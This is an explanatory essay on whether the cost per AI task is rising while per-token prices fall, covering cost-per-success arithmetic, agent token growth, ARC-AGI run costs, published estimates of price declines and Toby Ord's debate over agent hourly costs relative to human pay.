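# Is AI's cost per task rising even as per-token prices fall?

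## What makes up the cost of a task, and how it is measured

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for the use of their language models by the token. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. The price of a token for a model of any given ability has fallen many times over each year, yet many customers' bills have gone up. Bills can rise while prices fall because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it takes, and newer ways of using models take far more.

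The spending here is on inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, rather than on training. In the simplest case, a person types a question and the model writes an answer, each a few hundred tokens long. Two later developments increased the number of tokens used per task. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. An agent is a model run in a loop. It takes a step, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result, and takes another step, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Many agents run on reasoning models, so a customer can pay for both the long working and the repeated steps.

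### Cost per attempt and cost per success

A model's list price, the posted price per million tokens before any discount, has two main parts: one for input, the text the model reads, and a higher one for output, the text it writes. One try at a task therefore costs

cost per attempt = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Some tries fail, and the customer pays for those too. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, brought this into the sum by dividing by the chance of success:

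cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success

Dividing the cost of a try by the success rate R gives the average cost of a success. This assumes that each try costs about the same and succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, so the first success takes 1/R tries on average. A model needs two tries on average if it succeeds half the time and ten if it succeeds a tenth of the time. For a model that never succeeds, the figure is infinite, which is appropriate because no number of tries would complete the task.

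Applying the formula to a set of tasks using the overall success rate can understate the cost. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its overall success rate is 50%, which implies two tries per success. But the easy tasks need about 1.1 tries each and the hard ones need ten, for an average of nearly 5.6. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the figure for each problem before averaging. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking, since a person or program has to recognise the right answer.

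The cost of a successful run can be far lower than the cost per problem solved, which also includes failed attempts. In an evaluation quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on 68 mathematics problems and solved five. Two of the successful runs cost $218 and $247, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. These figures are second-hand, so some caution is warranted.

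### Why the token counts grow

Providers bill reasoning tokens as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it add 20 cents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) from the input, output, reasoning and cached tokens that each model used. It notes that a reasoning model can cost more to run than its rivals even if its price per token is lower.

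Agents also use many input tokens. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the software around it typically resends the instructions, the files opened so far, and the earlier actions and their results at every step. Engineers call this record the context. If it starts at 11,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, then at the fortieth step the model reads 89,000 tokens to write perhaps 1,000. Over the 40 steps it reads 2 million tokens, although only 89,000 of them are new. Total input grows faster than the number of steps, so an agent that continued to 80 steps would read 7.2 million tokens, 3.6 times as many.

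Caching offsets a good part of this. When a request opens with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation on that text, and it charges less for those tokens. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the $8 charged for fresh input. Caching does not reduce the cost of output.

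Repeated attempts add to the cost of a task. A customer whose agent fails may run it again. Developers also have a model try the same problem many times and keep the most common answer, or the first one that passes a test.

### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. They assume a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is the list price of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. The agent just described takes 40 steps, with an average context of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of output per step.

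| Illustrative case | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer, 500 tokens in and 500 out | $0.001 | $0.005 | $0.006 |
| Agent, one attempt, no caching | $4.00 | $0.40 | $4.40 |
| Agent, one attempt, 90% of input cached at a tenth of the price | $0.76 | $0.40 | $1.16 |
| The cached agent, per success at 50% reliability | $1.52 | $0.80 | $2.32 |
| The cached agent, one attempt, after a tenfold price cut | $0.076 | $0.04 | $0.116 |

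In the last row, per-token prices fall by 90%, but a customer who has moved from chat to agents still pays about 19 times what the original chat answer cost. Whether this means AI has become more expensive depends partly on how "more expensive" is defined, because the customer is now buying 40 steps of work instead of a paragraph.

The example also shows that the list price can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. OpenAI set GPT-6.2 Astra's list price at $8 and $40, 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, and cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.40. Together, these changes would reduce the cost of an attempt by the cached agent in the table from $5.80 to $3.92, or by 32%. A chat user with nothing in the cache would save only 20%.

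### How evaluators report cost

A benchmark score is often reported as just a percentage, but a developer can raise it by spending more on computing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites the programming system AlphaCode in its review of ways to measure agents: accuracy rose from close to zero on a single try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. METR says evaluators can account for this by comparing scores at a fixed level of spending, or by comparing how much it costs to reach a given score. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the cost of every run, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more spending.

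François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, treats cost as part of the ability he is trying to measure. Each puzzle in the original set shows a few small coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Untrained people do this well, but programs that simply enumerated candidate solutions had also scored as much as 50% years before language models came close. A score alone therefore cannot distinguish a solver that grasps the rule from one that tries everything. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task.

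ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the foundation's December 2024 test of a preview version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at two settings. With six tries at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% for about $27 a task. With 1,024 tries, it scored 87.5% for $4,560 a task, about 170 times the cost for 12 more percentage points. Chollet noted that people would solve the same puzzles for about $5 each. The results led the foundation to make efficiency "a required metric" from then on.

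The $4,560 figure is a revision. OpenAI had not yet priced o3, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) reported that the first estimate, about $3,000 a task, had risen to nearly $30,000 once ARC Prize used the prices of o1-pro. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gave the current figure. The token count stayed at about 57 million a task throughout. Dollar cost is a reasonable proxy for efficiency (ARC Prize calls it an initial proxy), but unlike a token count, it changes when a company changes its prices.

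Later models reached the same score for very little money. About a year after the o3 run, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* compared it with GPT-5.2 Pro and called the gains in computational efficiency "stark". By the middle of 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its lowest effort setting, scored 88.0% for 67 cents a task. The cost per task had fallen by a factor of several thousand in about a year and a half, though the o3 run was extremely expensive even for its time.

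Meanwhile the foundation had moved on to harder tests, and the costs went back up.

| Test | Model and date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 1,024 tries, December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort, mid-2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort, mid-2026 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up, September 2026 | 62.7% | about $475 |
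| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept, September 2026 | 99.9% | about $342 |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a model has to discover the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of the whole set as $26,098 and $18,817 for the two runs in the table; dividing by the 55 games gives the cost per task. The two runs differ mainly in the software around the model. In the standard set-up, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote, while in the other it kept its reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. On the games Astra solved in both set-ups, keeping the reasoning cut total tokens by 49%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

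Reducing a model's reasoning can also save tokens on each step but use more over the whole task. In the standard set-up, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with its reasoning switched off, while at maximum effort it cost little more than half as much and scored 62.7%. This is probably because a model that has not understood a game keeps making moves, and it has to reread the context for each one.

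Astra's runs also show that a model can be efficient in the number of moves it makes but not in cost. At maximum effort with its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, but it cost hundreds of dollars a game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 for each game attempted, before bonuses. Scores have risen since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with its reasoning kept and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

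Puzzles and games are a narrow sample of what people pay for. Artificial Analysis tests models on a broader set of tasks, including scientific and agentic work, combines the results into an Intelligence Index, and publishes cost per task and output tokens per task beside the score. GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $4 a task on this index, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). At Astra's list price, $4 would buy 100,000 output tokens if none of it went to input tokens.

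Comparisons between models are more informative because the cost formula shows where a difference comes from. GPT-6.2 Sol matches the index score of the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's list prices are a fifth of Astra's, so price alone would have reduced the cost to 20%. The further reduction of a quarter, from 20% to about 15%, must come from Sol using fewer tokens or drawing more of them from the cache.

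Claude Fable 5.1 costs 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75%, according to Artificial Analysis data reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Unless Anthropic raised its other prices, the newer model must use enough extra tokens to more than offset the discount.

The question "Is AI getting more expensive?" can refer to any of four measures, and people arguing about it often use different ones. The fixed-performance price is the least it costs, at a given date, to reach a set score on a benchmark. The fall from $4,560 to 67 cents was in this price. The record-performance cost is the cost of running the best-scoring model available at the time. The cost ratio compares the inference cost of a task with the cost of paying a person to do it. The fourth measure is the total that customers and AI companies spend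 once cheaper tokens have led people to use more of them.

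## How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

To measure how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls, a researcher picks a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fits an exponential curve to those models' prices. The curve gives the factor by which the price falls each year.

The table below does this for a score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% when it came out in March 2023, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the table's prices with *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025).

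| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the price fell 40-fold a year. The first and last rows alone give a lower rate, about 27-fold, because the fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The rate also depends a good deal on which months it covers, since most of the fall came in the six months between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the price hardly changed over the next seven.

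### The early estimates, per token

The best-known early estimate comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It tracks the price of scoring 42 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could reach that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small Llama model did so for $0.06, so the price fell by an average of tenfold a year. The firm has an interest in good news about AI, but Epoch AI's table supports its estimate, with the price of matching GPT-3's score on the same exam falling from $60 to $0.07 over almost the same period.

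Across six benchmarks, Cottier and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The 900-fold figure, for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is shaky because it rests on four models released within seven months. Their prices fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 60-fold, which becomes 900-fold only when the fitted line is extended to a full year. Epoch AI itself cautioned that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist.

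Both studies priced tokens and ignored how many each model used, so they missed the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

### Pricing the answer instead of the token

In Epoch AI's next study, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Emberson and Roodman fixed this by measuring the cost per question. They looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The cost fell faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold.

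The main example in Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is OpenAI's o3, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. They report that GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. They date o3 to January 2025, but another Epoch AI table gives April, which would shorten the interval to about 15 months. Either way, the price fell much faster than the average rate of 13-fold a year, which would have brought 30 cents down to a little over half a cent in 18 months.

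The example is less of an outlier once we account for the age of the performance level. When a model first reaches a new level, the cost of that level falls 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early drop is a shrinking markup rather than cheaper computing. A business that needs only a two-year-old level of performance can budget for a yearly decline closer to 4.7-fold than 13-fold.

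Exam questions and chess puzzles also differ greatly from the agent work described earlier. One reader of the summary expected the cost of finished work in production to fall much more slowly, because it needs retries, checking and a person to sign it off. There is some evidence against this. The consultancy CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) puts the fall at about 30-fold in a year, using Artificial Analysis's cost per task. That measure covers some agentic work but excludes the cost of human sign-off.

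### How much of the fall comes from better methods

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure software work directly, alongside science and mathematics questions. They combined Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then regressed the log of each benchmark run's cost on the model's score and the date, so the date term shows how cost changes at a constant score. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since cost-conscious customers would choose among those.

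On this basis, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics, which the paper rounds to 5 to 10 times. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for a model to fix, is the only benchmark in the study that resembles paid work. Its central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but that rests on only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half, which is consistent with no fall.

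In the same paper, Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the causes, starting with open-weight models, which are published for anyone to run. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the computing. For these models, the cost of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics problems. Some of that decline comes from hardware, because the cost of a fixed amount of computing drops by about 30% a year. Removing the hardware effect leaves a decline of roughly 3-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and small models trained to imitate large ones. They interpret the faster fall among closed models as the effect of competition on profit margins.

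The 3-fold figure is what remains after removing the estimated effects of the other causes, so any error in those estimates carries over into it. It also depends on the choice of models. Among all open-weight models, including those that an earlier model had already beaten on both cost and score, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year before the hardware adjustment, and the interval includes a rise. Better methods probably explain a good part of the decline among the models with the best scores for their cost, but the evidence that they lowered costs for models in general is much weaker.

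Appenzeller's list of causes includes several of these methods. Developers store a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces the memory and data movement needed. They also train small models on far more text than earlier theory recommended. By late 2024, a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) could outperform a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. Some of these savings have a limit, since a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove.

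### What happened to posted prices

Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, reached a much lower figure in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu built a hedonic index, the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for computers, to estimate how the price per token changed from month to month for a model of constant capability. The index draws on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and a single capability scale fitted to thousands of benchmark scores.

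The price of a fixed level of performance fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that follows each model's own price fell 7% a year. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and that index doesn't capture the improvement. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole 40% comes from customers getting more capable models for their money.

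The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small GPT-5 models entered the data. For January to July 2026, the central estimate is that the index rose about 5%, though the interval also allows a moderate fall.

The capability scale is the weak point. Six of the ten benchmarks that link the scale together show signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changes the ranking of models, but it changes the distances between them, which the index depends on. Zhu's central estimates of the annual fall range from 29% to 59%, depending on which benchmarks he kept and how he handled measurement error. In two of the six combinations, the interval includes zero.

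Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task but could not tell whether it was rising or falling. Two of his three series rise, one falls, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The first version of the paper reported a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew in the November 2026 version, but secondary articles still quote it.

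### Why 13-fold and 40% can both be right

A 13-fold fall is a fall of 92%, so the two headline figures are far apart even in the same units.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Tokens, cheapest model at a set score | 2021–2024 | 90% (10-fold) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Questions, cheapest route to a set score | 2023–2026 | 92% (13-fold) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs, efficient models | 2024–2025 | 80–90% (5- to 10-fold) |
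| Zhu, all listings | Tokens, adjusted for capability | 2025–2026 | 40% (1.7-fold) |
| Zhu, existing models only | Tokens, each model's own price | 2025–2026 | 7% (1.1-fold) |

Much of the gap arises because one measure tracks the cheapest option and the other tracks the whole market. Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $10 per million tokens, and an eleventh with the same ability arrives at $0.10. The lowest price for that ability falls by 99%. But the ten older models are still on sale at $10, so an index that weights every listing equally, as Zhu's does, falls by only 34%.

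This is only part of the explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing above two fixed levels of capability, and its price per token fell by only 37% and 57% a year. Emberson and Roodman's data also start in 2023, before Zhu's, and their measure includes the saving when a newer model needs fewer tokens per question, which Zhu's token prices leave out. Zhu's per-task data can't settle the matter, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study.

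The rate of decline also depends heavily on which models people use. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that capability-adjusted prices fell about 7-fold a year when he weighted the models equally and about 22-fold when he weighted them by the tokens customers bought. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that customers were moving towards cheaper options. A customer who retests the market every few months and switches models can get roughly Epoch AI's rate of decline, while one who stays with the same model gets about 7%.

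### Whether low prices reflect low costs

Investors have given AI companies plenty of money, so the companies can sell below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, argued that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

Subsidies could plausibly halve a price or produce a steep drop in a single year, but most of a fall of a thousandfold or more has to come from lower costs. Suppose a company charged exactly what it cost to serve customers in 2023, and that cost never changed. To cut its price 13-fold a year, it would have to cover 92% of the cost itself after one year, 99.4% after two and 99.95% after three.

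The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful case because it has started price wars and published its serving costs. In May 2024 it offered its V2 model for 1 yuan, about 14 cents, per million input tokens. Within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu responded with price cuts. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two models free. Costs don't fall that much in a few weeks, so the companies must have funded these cuts largely from their margins or investors' money.

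The low prices of DeepSeek's later models were harder to dismiss as the result of a price war. Epoch AI's table lists DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, at $0.48 per million tokens with a score of 57% on GPQA Diamond. Six months earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 56% at $6.00 per million tokens. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $60. Investors feared that AI might need fewer expensive chips, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

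DeepSeek then published figures for one day of serving V3 and R1. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, the chips cost $87,072. Billing every token at R1's prices would have brought in $562,027, for a theoretical margin of about 85% of revenue (DeepSeek expressed the profit as 545% of cost). DeepSeek acknowledged that its actual revenue was much lower, because V3 was priced lower than R1, the app was free and there were discounts at night. The calculation also omits the cost of training and staff. Still, if the figures are right, R1's list price was well above the cost of running the model, despite being a small fraction of o1's price.

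The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that DeepSeek made a further 75% price cut permanent in May 2026 and cut the price of cached tokens to almost zero. This is weak evidence, and we can't tell from the 2025 cost figures whether the newer prices cover costs. Investors are still willing to pay for growth in this market. Fortune (2026) describes a Chinese AI company that was at times valued at more than $127 billion, with revenue of $106 million the year before. Its shares then fell 40% in two days when a rival, Moonshot, launched Kimi K3.

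American companies have since cut prices too. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%, to $2 and $12, and left the price of its flagship, Sol, unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency gains. Sol had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs the models, which helped cut the cost of serving by 20%, and had run experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if those two gains multiply, they lower costs by about 30%. The rest of Luna's 80% cut must come from savings that OpenAI did not list, or from a lower profit margin.

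Competition gave Anthropic a reason to accept a lower margin. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that customers with rising bills were moving to Moonshot and DeepSeek, and that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance, though competition from open models is probably one reason for that.

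Zhu's index ends in July 2026, so the flat stretch he found that year came almost entirely before OpenAI's cuts.

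## What the best performance costs, and whether it is outpacing human pay

Customers who insist on the best available model face rising costs, even as the cost of reaching a set score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

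The best performance can get more expensive even as inference gets cheaper, because the top score keeps rising. In the paper's example, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but raising the top score by 1% takes 100 times as much of it. Reaching the new top score then costs ten times what reaching the old one did, while the old score costs a tenth of what it used to.

The range is based on very few models. Only seven set a record on GPQA Diamond, and only five did on each of the other two benchmarks, so one unusually expensive release could change the rate substantially. It is also unclear how much of the progress came from the extra spending. Controlling for cost in the regression cut the rate of improvement in scores by about half among the models that offered the best value on GPQA Diamond, but made no difference among the seven record-holders.

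The questions on these benchmarks stay the same from year to year, and so does the time a person needs to answer them. When the cost of record performance rises, it therefore also rises relative to human pay, though from a low base. Agent work is harder to judge because newer models are given longer jobs, which may be the only reason the cost is higher.

### Ord's argument about paying at every use

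Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has made the best-known case that the cost of AI progress is moving from training to use. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he considered a future in which most added computing goes into running models, known as inference. He suggested as a rule of thumb that ten times more inference is worth about as much as five times more pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text. But a company can spread the one-time cost of pre-training over all its users, while inference adds a cost every time the model is used.

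Ord went on to argue that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from this kind of spending, according to the summary of his essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). Part of his evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics exam, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

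That is a lot to conclude from one chart, especially one with no numbers on its horizontal axes. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord by citing other research in which a better training method more than doubled the slope. But he agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which customers must pay for.

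If Ord is right, access to AI would depend more on how much each user can spend. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expected that open-weight models would then become somewhat less important. A downloaded model is of limited use to someone who can't afford to run it for long. Gundlach and colleagues also warned that the best performance might become limited to a small group of big spenders.

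How much that would matter depends on the work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a user whose inference budget keeps growing with one who benefits only from falling costs. On an exam marked out of 100, the richer user's lead must eventually shrink, because neither can score more than 100. But if each tenfold cut in the error rate is equally valuable, the gap in value keeps widening.

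### The hourly cost of an agent

METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. Horizons have grown exponentially for years, and in December 2025 Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether costs were growing even faster. If horizons and costs both triple each year, an agent's cost relative to a person's stays the same. If costs grow faster, agents become more expensive relative to people even as they become more capable.

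Ord's hourly cost is what a model costs to run on a task as long as its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $10 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $5.

Ord derived these figures from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows how each model's horizon lengthens as the money available per task increases. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. Ord could not use METR's total spending on each model, because METR runs models until more spending stops helping, and often well past that point.

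For each model, Ord drew the cheapest of these lines that still touches its curve. He called the point of contact the model's sweet spot, because its hourly cost is lowest there. Below the sweet spot, doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon. Above it, returns diminish. Ord placed the saturation point where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admitted this threshold was somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves visibly flatten.

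The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply beyond that point. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rose from about $10 to $240 while the task became less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt, with a 50% chance of failure.

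Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that some were already close to human pay. He concluded that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend, and that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind that trend.

Ord acknowledged that his chart covered only a few models and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date, which is needed to show a change over time. Some models also did not submit answers until the last moment, which distorted the ends of their curves. Most importantly, METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive older model. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower and warned against relying on the comparison with human pay for those models.

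### What the individual runs cost

In 2026 a critic of Ord's essay used METR's public data to calculate the cost of individual runs. Among successful runs on tasks close to each model's horizon, the median cost was about 3% of the human cost. This ratio did not rise from one leading model to the next, even as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The critic then estimated how quickly horizons would have grown under a spending cap, counting a run as a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of human pay. Horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grew 12- to 16-fold a year, whether the cap was 1/4 of human pay, 1/32 of it, or there was no cap. There was therefore little sign that the growth depended on high spending.

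The two analyses differ so much because the cost on METR's chart is the most a model may spend on any one task. A 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, so successes on four-hour tasks help raise the horizon, and the limit must be high enough to cover those tasks. Ord divided this limit by the horizon, which for GPT-5 amounts to dividing the price of a four-hour task by about 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method a horizon of that length requires a limit of more than $10.

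The objection seems right to me as accounting, because a customer pays for the tokens an agent uses, not for the limit.

The method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 for some models and 64 for others. This also undermines the trend, because errors this uneven could create an upward slope or hide one. With updated prices, a simplified version of Ord's method gives $5 to $59 an hour, well below an engineer's $120.

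### Counting the failures

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, but half of all runs fail at the 50% horizon. The table shows how the cost of a finished task changes under illustrative assumptions.

| If a successful try costs 3% of human pay and half of all tries fail | Cost per finished task, as a share of human pay |
|---|---|
| Failed tries cost the same as successful ones | 6% |
| Failed tries cost five times as much | 18% |
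| Failed tries cost the same, and checking each try takes a person a tenth of the task's normal time | 26% |
| The customer tries once, then pays a person to do the tasks that failed | 53% |

The first three rows assume that retrying a failed task may work. If the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, the last row is more realistic. The agent still saves money in that case, but far less than the 3% figure implies, and the last row doesn't include the cost of noticing the failures.

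When the critic included failed runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, but hardly changed for most other models, so the second row is too pessimistic for most models. Checking and human rework probably matter more than token costs.

The human side of the ratio also makes agents look too cheap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little context. An employee who already knows the project would finish sooner and cost less. The tasks are also self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. Correcting for these differences would raise the ratio of agent cost to human cost, but the corrections would have to grow from one model to the next to produce the upward trend that Ord described.

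### Bigger bills for bigger jobs

Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does a four-hour task for $16. The cost per task has quadrupled, but an engineer would also cost four times as much, $480 instead of $120, so both models cost about 3% of human pay. If the successor needs $64 for the four-hour task, it costs 13% of human pay, and some of the improvement has come from heavier spending. Agents get closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper only when their cost rises as a share of human pay.

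Denain credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for pointing out that even the initial cost of a new capability should be compared with what a person would charge. Ord already makes that comparison when he calculates AI's hourly cost, so he and his critics largely agree on what to measure. They disagree about whether AI's cost has risen relative to human pay, and the prices of individual runs are better evidence on that than the limits on METR's chart.

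Denain's main objection is that Ord's analysis could not show how quickly a model's abilities become cheaper after its release, because it included only models that were among the best available when they came out. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost had fallen about 3-fold in eight months.

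Denain estimated that costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, even Ord's highest figure, $350 an hour for o3, would fall below $120 in about six to eight months. The decline may be slower outside benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in other work.

Ord had allowed for this delay, writing that people would have to wait for the cost of new capabilities to fall. His more worrying claim was that the delay would keep getting longer. That would require each new capability to cost a higher multiple of human pay when it first appears than the last one did. If that multiple tripled every year, the wait would grow by roughly six to eight months each year, but there is no such rise in the run-level data.

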